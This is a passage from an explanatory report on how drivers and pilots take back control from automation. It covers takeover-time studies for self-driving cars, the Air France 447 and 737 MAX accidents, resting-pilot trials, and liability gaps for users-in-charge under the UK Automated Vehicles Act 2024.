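Too much notice may also cause problems, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. They offer this as a qualitative pattern, and nobody has yet measured where the peak lies for different drivers and situations. Preferences also vary. Participants in one study found a ten-second budget acceptable, while older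 participants in another preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Takeover time is therefore a doubtful measure of fault. A driver who responds after six seconds might have been careless, or she might have been checking that the next lane was clear.

### What simulators leave out

Participants know they will have to take over, because researchers brief them on the system, let them practise and then often ask for several takeovers in one session. In the experiment with nine situations, the request came within a minute of the automation starting. In a well-known study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. An owner of a self-driving car might commute for weeks without an unplanned request. People respond about a second faster on their second attempt and half a second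 faster when they can anticipate the request, so the owner would probably be slower than the simulator averages suggest.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a crash in a simulator hurts nobody and participants may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators can still show which conditions make people faster or slower, even if the times are inaccurate. It is therefore reasonable to believe that holding a tablet slows people down, though the figure of 1.33 seconds is less reliable.

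Better simulators don't obviously solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that a simulator's realism had no significant effect on average takeover times, which is mildly reassuring about the cheaper ones. But even the most expensive simulator doesn't put drivers in real traffic. Of the 129 studies, Martens and Zhang count only three on public roads and two on test tracks.

### Takeovers in real cars

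The few studies in real traffic are fairly encouraging. Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023), in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, gave 30 people four takeover requests each on public roads, each after five or six minutes of automated driving. The participants were free to do something else while the automation was on. They were already looking at the road ahead for 38% of the requests. In most cases they looked at the instrument panel first, then put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator and switched off the automation. Everyone switched it off within ten seconds.

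This is good evidence that most people can respond in time when the drive is short and the situation is not critical, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. If 120 requests produce no late responses, the true rate of late responses could still be as high as about 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The uncertainty is actually greater, because that calculation treats the requests as independent and they were made to only 30 people.

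The test-track experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues added a hazard. Seventeen Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car that seemed to drive itself, though a person hidden in the back seat was steering. They played a game on a tablet while the car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, they received a takeover request, and a few seconds later the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a lane of traffic cones. Nobody crashed, and the drivers started steering around the cones at about the same time as when driving manually, or earlier, although their speed and acceleration were slightly higher.

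Researchers had often seen worse driving after automation in simulators than in this study. The difference may be due to this study's more realistic setting or to its design. Most of the simulator studies had drivers approach a broken-down vehicle at more than 100 km/h, whereas these drivers were slower and had about 9 to 11 seconds between the request to take over and the first cone. Pipkorn and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

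A much larger study, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), covers ordinary driving with Level 2 systems, where the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 that were made for reasons other than turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light. In 65.6% of the cases where these drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged. Usually no request had prompted them, so there was no takeover time in the ordinary sense.

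Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the system had switched off. A situation can therefore keep deteriorating for a second or more after an attentive driver has control, and someone who has just looked up from a book would presumably need longer. The takeover itself did not necessarily make matters worse, because drivers tend to intervene when a gap is already shrinking, and a car cannot slow down instantly.

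Real cars may also give far less warning than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports vehicle tests in which one car requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another an average of 0.47 seconds before. Almost no driver who waited for such a request could respond in time.

### Long drives, sleep and people who never respond

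Most experiments involve minutes of automated driving, while real motorway trips can last for hours. Pipkorn and colleagues cite simulator studies in which longer periods of automation led to slower responses and more uncontrolled manoeuvres, but also at least one that found no effect. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* (2025), a literature review, lists the length of the automated drive among the influences on drowsiness, with age, sleep problems and the driver's other activities. It concludes that researchers do not yet know how drowsiness impairs a takeover. An absorbing activity may keep a tired driver awake even though it takes her eyes off the road, so banning all activities could make drivers drowsier.

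People take much longer to take back control after sleeping. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), nine people completed 33 simulated drives in which they took over after a nap. They took 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at most. A car travelling at 70 miles an hour covers 1.75 miles in 1.5 minutes. The participants were under no time pressure, so the times reflect what felt comfortable, and they would surely have been faster in an emergency.

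In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues told 24 volunteers to sleep no more than four hours the night before the test, then let them nap in a reclined simulator seat for 20, 40 or 60 minutes. An alarm woke them, and they had 30 seconds to take over before the car stopped. The volunteers made more driving errors after waking from the deeper stages of sleep, but their takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage. The increase after deeper sleep was not statistically significant. Takeover time would therefore have been a misleading guide to which drivers were likely to make errors.

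Brain recordings suggest why. After deep sleep, the volunteers' brains still showed the slow activity associated with drowsiness, but their hearts were beating faster. Tomzig and colleagues think stress may explain the raised heart rate. The alarm had prepared these drivers to act before they could think clearly. British rules require the user-in-charge to stay awake, but she might doze off anyway, particularly if she hasn't had to take over for an hour.

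Some people don't respond at all. This is a particular danger in a silent failure, when the automation makes a mistake without asking the driver to take over. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), which describes a study with Dresden University of Technology, reports that a second activity made it harder for drivers to detect system errors. It also identifies trust in the automation as an important factor. A driver who believes the car will always warn her has little reason to look up without a warning.

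### Why averages mislead

A time budget for taking back control has to work for the many drivers who are slower than average, so an average reaction time should not be treated as a safety threshold. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* gives an average of about 2.72 seconds, the same as in the 2019 meta-analysis, but says that people generally consider it "the minimum time required for a driver to safely regain control".

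Takeover times are usually right-skewed, which means that most people respond fairly quickly while a few take very much longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in situations that were not critical. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a simple way to represent this pattern. If the mean is m, the standard deviation is s and the time budget is B, then:

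σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

μ = ln m − σ²/2

Share of drivers who are late = 1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

Suppose the mean is six seconds, the standard deviation is three and the budget is ten. These inputs are illustrative, although a standard deviation of half the mean is within the range in the experiments Liang and colleagues tabulate. Then σ² is ln 1.25, about 0.223, so σ is about 0.472 and μ is about 1.680. The logarithm of ten is 2.303, which is 1.32 standard deviations above μ. About 9% of drivers would be late, even though the mean is four seconds below the budget.

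The table repeats the calculation with other illustrative inputs. The last row adds the assumption that one driver in 100 never responds, perhaps because she is asleep.

| Mean takeover time | Standard deviation | Never respond | Late after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 3 s | None | About 9% |
| 3 s | 1.5 s | None | About 0.3% |
| 3 s | 3 s | None | About 3% |
| 3 s | 1.5 s | 1% | About 1.3% |

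Halving both the mean and the spread cuts the share of late drivers by a factor of about 35. That share can also differ more than tenfold between two groups with the same three-second average if response times vary more in one group. In the last row, people who never respond account for most of the failures. Researchers often leave such people out when they report an average, which here would miss most of the failures.

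The same method works for choosing a budget. For the slower group in the first row, a budget of about 23 seconds would leave only one driver in 1,000 late.

These percentages are not crash rates, because a late driver may be safe if the car stops itself, and one who responds in time may still steer into a lorry. The calculation assumes that the time budget does not affect how fast people respond, but the evidence shows that it does. Cutting off results from a 30-second budget at ten seconds would not show how many drivers would be late with a ten-second budget, because some of the slower ones would have hurried. Estimates of the longest takeover times are guesswork unless they are based on a great many observed takeovers.

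Zhang and colleagues say their meta-analysis cannot establish what time budget is safe. A sleeping driver's response might be slower than 99.999% of all responses, and a typical experiment, with about 20 participants, is unlikely to include one that slow. They ask researchers to publish the time for every takeover so that others can study the slow responses.

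## What has aviation learned about returning control to pilots?

Airline pilots have been taking control back from automation for decades, and flight recorders let investigators reconstruct failures to the second. Pilots have handled these handovers better than the famous accidents suggest. Many crews have lost their autopilot without warning and kept the aircraft safe. In the best-known failure, Air France 447, a pilot took the controls almost at once, but the crew never worked out what was wrong.

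### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why such failures are likely, writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they can only automate the parts they know how to specify. Operators are left with the rest, including the rare and difficult cases, and lose the everyday practice that would have prepared them.

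Manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent a long time watching automation may perform like a beginner. If the readings swing after he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his correction. He has also probably taken over because something went wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

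He also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over quickly can act only on minimal information, like the driver in the roadworks example who is steering before she has seen the lorry.

Asking the operator to watch the automation doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies going back to 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Keeping a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and people are bad at checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Automation can also hide a developing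 fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Her solutions depend on how fast the failure is and whether the system can stop. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, it should happen automatically. If a failure leaves only a few seconds, the response must also be automatic, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the system should not be built. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so someone or something has to stabilise it. Well-practised manual responses can give the crew time to think. She therefore calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

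Bainbridge acknowledges that automation can improve performance. She cites research in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air safety investigation authority (BEA), describes the handover of control to the pilots in detail, though the BEA does not apportion blame.

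The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and when the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected.

| Seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The copilot in the right seat says "I have the controls" |
| 2 | The aircraft has rolled about 8 degrees to the right |
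| 5 | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| About 60 | All three speed displays agree |
| 97 | The captain returns |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot flying raised it to as much as 11 degrees above the horizon within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. He kept making nose-up inputs after the second stall warning began.

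The aircraft was difficult to fly when the autopilot returned control to the pilots. It was close to the highest altitude at which it could fly, in turbulence and starting to roll, with less thrust than it needed for level flight. The flight control software had also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. Even so, the pilots did not need to do much immediately. In a simulation with no pilot inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled, but its height and pitch changed very little.

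The crew knew that the autopilot was off but not why. The software had changed modes because it detected a pattern typical of iced-up probes, but the pilots received no message that their airspeed readings were unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. A separate alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The guidance bars that show a pilot where to point the nose disappeared and came back, and just before that warning they pointed slightly up.

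The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds were so low that the computers rejected the data from the sensors. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the data became valid and the warning started again. The BEA found that at least twice he appeared to respond by pulling up, which silenced it.

The captain had been away for just under ten minutes. When he returned, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, roughly where he had left it, but it was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. The BEA concluded that he would have needed to question them about the sequence of events to diagnose the problem, and there was no time. Bainbridge's plant operators had a quarter of an hour or more to learn such things.

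### What other crews did

The BEA also examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed while cruising. Of the evidence here, this review comes closest to a study of how crews respond when an autopilot disconnects unexpectedly, and its results are mostly reassuring. The autopilot disconnected on every flight, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits of speed and altitude. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after a stall warning. The crews could later use the autopilot again on all 13 flights.

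However, the crews did not do what the manufacturer expected. Four failed to identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 had applied the written procedure for it. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. In statements from a wider set of 17 events, many crews said they had found the warning inconsistent with the situation. Crews generally stayed safe by keeping the aircraft in a normal cruising attitude, or descending a little, until the readings recovered.

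The BEA could study only events for which it had enough data, so these flights can't be used to estimate how often crews lose control. They do suggest that the prolonged climb on Air France 447 was unusual, although the crew's confusion was ordinary.

Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew about the icing events and worked on replacing the probes. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path, so nobody had examined why crews weren't using the procedure.

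### Startle, skill and rehearsed emergencies

The BEA attributes the pilot's first abrupt movements to startle and emotional shock, made worse by lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude. On a similar TAM flight in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disengaged, one of them as far as the control would go. They then pushed the nose down strongly in response to stall warnings, and the aircraft's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

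Startle explains the pilot's reactions in the first few seconds better than those in the following minute. The BEA says his continued nose-up inputs are much harder to understand. He may have been concentrating on the roll, or acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. These explanations are inferred from recordings, since nobody could measure what he felt or where he was looking.

The crew's logbooks illustrate Bainbridge's point about practice. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours but only 16 landings and 18 take-offs. The other copilot had flown the outbound leg to Rio to get the recent experience his qualifications required. An internal Air France safety report, written after earlier events, had found that the flying abilities of long-haul and newly trained pilots were sometimes poor. This evidence shows that total flying hours can be a poor measure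 of practice at flying by hand, though it doesn't prove that lost skill caused the accident.

Training had not adequately prepared the pilots for this situation. All three had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but the airline taught the emergency manoeuvre at low altitude, and the exercise did not include the long series of messages that appeared on the real flight. The BEA thinks this difference may explain why the copilots never connected what they saw with the procedure they had practised. Pilots also had little exposure to stalls in their initial training on an aircraft type and none in refresher training, yet the safety model depended on them responding to a stall warning within a few seconds.

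More simulator sessions might not have helped if they had repeated the same version of the failure. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators need to learn general strategies as well as specific responses. The BEA similarly argues that a better grasp of the physics of high-altitude flight could have helped the pilots realise they needed to descend, even without reliable speed readings.

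### The 737 MAX and "immediate" action

The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a less visible kind of shared control. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) operated only while the pilots were flying by hand. It moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. In the original version, a false reading from one sensor was enough to activate it. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. They had to use a separate pair of cutout switches to stop it altogether.

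A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, then reviewed Boeing's hazard assessment. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) relied on preliminary accident information, but its criticism of the testing does not depend on the final accident findings.

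Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and take "immediate action" to correct it. According to the passage that the NTSB quotes, the forces on the controls would therefore not last for "any significant duration". The passage does not define "immediate" in seconds.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and seeing how pilots responded, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, that fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the pilots faced several problems at once. Partly because of the assumed response, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous"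 or "catastrophic" and meant less strict safety requirements.

The NTSB compared the assumption with three flights:

- On the Lion Air flight immediately before the accident, a different crew in the same aircraft countered several nose-down movements before the captain used the cutout switches. He switched the system back on, the problem returned, and he cut it out again. The crew completed the flight using manual trim.
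- On the Lion Air accident flight, the first movement lasted ten seconds. After a pause while the flaps were extended, MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully in the last few cases.
- On the Ethiopian flight, the captain began to counter the first movement about three seconds after it ended. After the second, the crew discussed the cutout switches and the recorded data suggest that they used them. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About 32 seconds before impact, the data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position, and five seconds after two brief trim inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

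None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian captain's first correction was only partial, so, as in the driving experiments, the time to a first input is a poor measure of how well someone responded.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a fault might produce when they assume pilots will respond immediately. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions and to set standards for systems that show pilots what to do first. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found that existing methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so the report does not settle who was to blame.

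### Bringing back a resting pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about flying large airliners with one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. If something goes wrong, the resting pilot has to return and help with a problem that started while they were away. EASA commissioned simulator studies of these "extended minimum-crew operations".

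In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew faced a passenger's medical emergency and a double hydraulic failure. A first officer flew alone while the more senior pilot waited elsewhere in the building and returned about two minutes after the first officer called. Under the experimental procedure, the returning pilot could not act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

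Five of the nine broke the rule to wait in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one, often by helping with landing calculations. Several pilots said that the delay felt artificial. The pilots flying alone had to choose between waiting for the captain and diverting. One continued towards Iceland while he waited, which took him further from other airports. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer started a diversion without waiting, and in four of those the crew later changed the airport.

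One first officer chose Lisbon even though a runway closure meant landing with a strong tailwind. He recognised the mistake while explaining the situation to the returning captain. Another first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because a second alert sounded.

The returning pilots rated their situation awareness no lower than the lone pilots rated theirs, and most said the aircraft's status displays made it easy to catch up. Some said they could see the current situation but not what their colleague had already done. These results probably overstate how well the concept works, because nobody had actually slept and the A350's autopilot kept working after both failures. Nine crews are also too few to estimate how often such errors would occur.

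A smaller study did include sleep. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. In three crews, the captain had to wake the resting first officer early because the destination airport had closed, and an engine fire followed three minutes later. The other two crews faced the fire about an hour after the nap ended.

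The recently woken crews took an average of 1.0 minutes to press the engine fire button, compared with 0.9 for the others. They averaged 6.1 minutes to clear the warning, compared with 2.3, but that step is not urgent and one slow crew accounts for much of the difference. One recently woken pilot judged himself unfit to act, so the captain completed the actions and checked his own work as best he could. Average times can therefore be similar even when a crew has lost the help of its second pilot.

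Four of the five pilots who stayed on duty alone while the other pilot rested reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *eMCO-SiPO Report on pilot incapacitation management*, identify incapacitation of the lone pilot as one of the main hazards. The aircraft would have to detect this quickly and stay in a safe state until the resting pilot could take over. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations*, object that sensors for detecting incapacitation are unavailable or not reliable enough. They add that evidence from long-haul flights with extra pilots does not predict how boredom and sleep would affect a crew of two. They also note that a lone pilot may need the toilet unexpectedly, which would force an unplanned handover.

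EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that the single-pilot concept was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. It published its final report on 18 June 2025, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The agency said new cockpit technology and further research were needed first.

### What applies to cars

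Pilots have large advantages over drivers. They train for specific aircraft, practise emergencies in simulators and normally have a colleague to check what they do. They also tend to have more time. The long stall warning on Air France 447 began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. A ten-second transition period would have ended just before the copilot said they had lost the airspeed readings.

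In other respects, the driver's task is easier. A car can stop, even if stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, and drivers do not usually have to diagnose a technical fault before they can steer safely. The UK rules also require a self-driving car to keep driving throughout the transition period. But the Air France autopilot disconnected without notice, a problem more relevant to Level 2 cars.

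The closest aviation counterpart to the woman reading her book is the resting pilot, since neither has to monitor anything. The experimental procedure gave the pilot 15 minutes to recover from sleep. The driver might have ten seconds, though the figures aren't directly comparable because a user-in-charge has to stay awake. Both still need to find out what happened while they weren't monitoring, and the driver, unlike the pilot, has nobody to ask.

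Bainbridge's argument about skill probably applies more strongly to drivers than to pilots. Someone who lets her car handle every motorway trip will get less practice at motorway driving and, unlike a pilot, she has no regular simulator checks to make up for it. A new driver might never acquire the skill.

The lesson of the 737 MAX tests also applies to cars. Drivers in a quiet simulator might respond promptly to a single clear takeover request. On the road, the fault that caused the request could also trigger a lane-departure alarm and several dashboard warnings, just as the driver looks up to find the lane ahead closed. A carmaker would need to test all of these together to learn whether ten seconds is enough time to take over.

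## Where can the UK rules still misplace responsibility, and what do other countries do?

The UK rules are least clear about users who never respond to a transition demand. If a user-in-charge doesn't respond and her car stops in a live motorway lane, she could be prosecuted for a manoeuvre that engineers designed and a regulator approved. Whether a court would convict her depends on how it reads a few short provisions of the Act together. Some other countries expect more of users than Britain does, including that they notice certain problems without a transition demand.

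### The user who never responds

Suppose the woman with the book does nothing when the demand comes. After ten seconds, the car gives another alert, switches on its hazard lights and begins to slow in the middle lane. If it slows by two metres per second every second, it takes about 16 seconds and 245 metres to stop. A van then runs into the back of it.

The Law Commissions thought that if a car stopped in a motorway lane in this way, the user would be liable for the offence of stopping unnecessarily in an active lane. They thought the stop might also amount to careless or even dangerous driving. They did not want to make ignoring a transition demand an offence in itself, so a user whose car parked safely and legally at the side of the road would have committed no offence.

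The Law Commissions saw two safeguards: the user's liability and the car's own manoeuvre, which they expected to be at least a controlled stop in lane with the hazard lights flashing. Many respondents wanted more. Some said that a self-driving car should drive to a refuge or a service station, according to the Law Commissions' 2021 summary of responses. The Law Commissions replied that even a very capable system may have nowhere safe to stop, particularly on motorways where traffic uses every lane. But they wanted companies to disclose how often users are likely to miss a demand to take over, and suggested that road operators might close the lane immediately.

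Under section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the car must travel "safely and legally" during the transition period. If the user has not taken over by the end of that period, the car must "deal safely" with the situation, but the word "legally" does not appear. An authorised car may therefore be able to meet this requirement by stopping illegally.

Section 48(2) preserves the user's immunity after the deadline only if the offence results from a breach of that requirement. If the requirements call for a gradual stop with hazard lights and the car brakes sharply without them, the user has a good argument for immunity, but section 48(2) does not protect her if the car does what the regulator allowed. Less demanding requirements for the car therefore leave users without immunity more often.

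The prosecution still has to prove an offence after a user loses immunity. Section 49 treats the user as the driver, with two qualifications. Under section 49(2)(a), traffic law applies to her as it would to a driver who acted as she did. Section 49(2)(b) bars a court from treating the car's behaviour as brought about by her "when it is not in fact so brought about". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) do not explain either qualification.

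It is unclear whether she "in fact" brought about the stop. A prosecutor would argue that she did, because the car stopped as a result of her failure to take over. If doing nothing could never count as bringing something about, ending her immunity would achieve much less than the Law Commissions intended. The notes support the prosecutor's argument, describing the user as "responsible for the outcome of not taking back control", but they are not part of the Act and Parliament has not endorsed them.

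Her lawyer would answer that she touched nothing, and that other people decided months earlier that the car would stop in its lane. English criminal law does not usually hold people responsible for the results of doing nothing unless they had a duty to act. The Act defines a transition demand and attaches consequences to missing it, but does not explicitly impose a duty on the user to respond.

The answer may depend on the charge. To convict her of stopping on the motorway, a court would have to attribute the stop to her. A charge of careless driving could focus on her own conduct, and section 49(2)(a) would invite a comparison with a driver who sat through a series of alarms without touching the controls. That seems an easier case to prove, at least if she was awake and wanted to finish her chapter. A court would have to decide:

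- whether the car issued a valid demand and the transition period had ended
- whether the stop resulted from a breach of the requirement to deal safely with a user who does not respond
- whether she in fact brought about the stop, if the offence depends on it
- whether her own conduct was bad enough, if the offence requires fault.

She may struggle to meet even her light burden of proof on the second question, because the manufacturer will probably hold most of the evidence.

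The best defence of this scheme is that users need a reason to respond, and that the penalty will matter less as cars get better at finding safe places to stop, so the law will not need rewriting each time the technology improves. The threat of prosecution might well discourage someone from finishing a chapter before responding, or from setting off when tired, but it cannot make an unconscious person take the wheel.

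### One deadline for different people

A fixed transition period gives every driver the same time to take over, whether they were listening to the radio or have arthritis and were eating lunch. Takeover times vary widely even among healthy volunteers, and in one of the illustrative calculations above, about 9% of drivers would miss a ten-second deadline. Respondents to the Law Commissions also pointed to people who use adapted steering wheels or hand controls, or who drive from their own wheelchairs.

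Section 7 is clearer about who must be able to notice a demand to take control than about who must have time to respond. The demand must be perceptible to "anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge", with particular regard to disabilities. The transition period must be long enough for "the user-in-charge" to prepare and take control, which could mean every lawful user, a typical one or the person actually in the seat. If ministers plan for a typical user, slower people will lose their immunity through no fault of their own. The alert at the end of the period will not help them much, because it gives them no extra time before liability passes.

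A fixed deadline has advantages. Users can learn it, a data recorder can show when it expired, and nobody has to disclose their medical history to a carmaker. A user who is slow to respond also has some physical protection, because the car must still deal safely with her failure to take over. A personalised deadline might be fairer, but a user who did not know how long she had would be worse off than one with a short, familiar limit.

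The Act does not fix the number of seconds users have to take over, which leaves room for a compromise. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the Law Commissions that the period should reflect the activities users are typically allowed to do, such as eating or watching a film. Others thought ten seconds was far too short for taking over on the move, or that urgent situations might call for a shorter period. The Department for Transport has since asked whether transition demands should vary with the situation or with the user.

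### Safeguards that are only "reasonably practicable"

The limit on ministers' duty to secure the section 7 safeguards could also affect who is guilty of an offence. Under section 48(1), the user loses her immunity if the car's demand met the requirements, even if those requirements were inadequate for her.

Suppose ministers require a vibrating seat but decide it is impracticable to make the vibration strong enough for people with little feeling in their backs and legs. A deaf user with that condition could miss the sound, the light and the vibration while looking down at her book. The demand would still be valid, and she would lose her immunity when the period ended.

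Some qualification is hard to avoid because no alert reaches every possible user in every condition, and an absolute duty might keep all self-driving cars off the road, including ones much safer than human drivers. The car must also pass the self-driving test as a whole, so ministers cannot excuse a dangerous system merely because a better alert would be expensive. But the Act uses the same requirements to decide what a manufacturer must provide and whether a user was at fault, and what is practicable for a manufacturer is a poor guide to a particular user's fault.

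### Sudden illness

A user might also have a heart attack or stroke just before the deadline. The Law Commissions found that criminal law usually excuses drivers who could not have foreseen a medical emergency, but that the law on this is complicated and uncertain.

In England and Wales, the result depends on whether the cause came from outside the body. The Law Commissions illustrated this with two diabetic defendants. One had taken insulin and then failed to eat. The insulin was an external cause, so he could plead automatism, the defence that his actions were involuntary, which leads to an acquittal if it succeeds. The other had failed to take his insulin. His diabetes was an internal cause, so he had to plead insanity, which can lead to a hospital or supervision order. He would also have had to prove insanity, whereas the prosecution has to disprove automatism once a defendant has raised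 enough evidence of it.

Scots law is stricter because binding cases allow automatism only for external causes, which excludes a heart attack, although prosecutors appear not to insist on this in practice. The Law Commissions therefore recommended a specific defence for Scotland, which would have covered a user who had to resume driving when a transition demand expired but was seriously impaired by a sudden medical condition. She could not have relied on it if she had caused the condition or could reasonably have anticipated it, for instance if she had ignored the warning signs of low blood sugar.

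The Law Commissions did not recommend a matching defence for England and Wales, because the Law Commission there planned to return to the law of insanity and automatism as a whole. The Act's provisions on the user-in-charge contain no medical defence for either jurisdiction. A Scottish user who has a heart attack must rely on the prosecutor choosing not to prosecute, or on section 49(2)(b). An unconscious user perhaps has the strongest claim that she did not in fact bring about the stop.

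One defence of Parliament's choice is equal treatment. Someone who has a heart attack in an ordinary car faces the same unsatisfactory law, and her car will not bring itself to a controlled stop. But an ordinary driver does not become liable for missing a deadline while unconscious, as a user-in-charge can. The insurer AXA UK wanted an explicit exemption for a proven health emergency, and the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders wanted changes to the motorway regulations. Ministers may be able to change those regulations without a new Act, because section 50 lets them clarify how existing traffic laws apply to a user-in-charge.

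A broader defence for anyone who could not reasonably have responded in time would cover users who fall ill, miss the vibration alert, or are careful but slow to respond. Dishonest users could also try to claim it, though the car's records would often help to check their claims.

### Taking over too early

The Act also leaves some doubt about a user who responds quickly but is still disoriented. The protection in section 47(3) for problems the car caused depends on whether her driving was good enough "in the circumstances", but the Act does not specify whether those circumstances include her having been reading a few seconds earlier.

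The Law Commissions clearly meant them to when they widened their original test. But the Department for Transport's explanatory notes and its 2025 summary both come close to the stricter wording the Commissions rejected.

If the car did nothing wrong, section 47(3) may not help the driver. Suppose the woman takes the wheel at second four and misses a temporary speed limit sign because she is still getting her bearings. A speeding conviction does not require proof of careless driving, so her confusion is no defence. She might argue that issuing the demand too late was "something done by the vehicle", but a court would have to accept that reading.

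Section 48(1) also creates a timing problem, because it removes immunity for any act that takes place after a valid demand "has been issued" and the transition period "has ended". Suppose the car drifts at second six of a ten-second transition period, the user takes over at second seven, and the drift leads to an unavoidable collision at second 11. Read literally, section 48(1) applies because the period has ended, so she loses the protection of section 47(3) even though she took over in time. Parliament can hardly have intended this. The explanatory notes describe section 48(1) as a consequence of not taking back control when asked, so a court would have good reason to apply it only to users who failed to do so.

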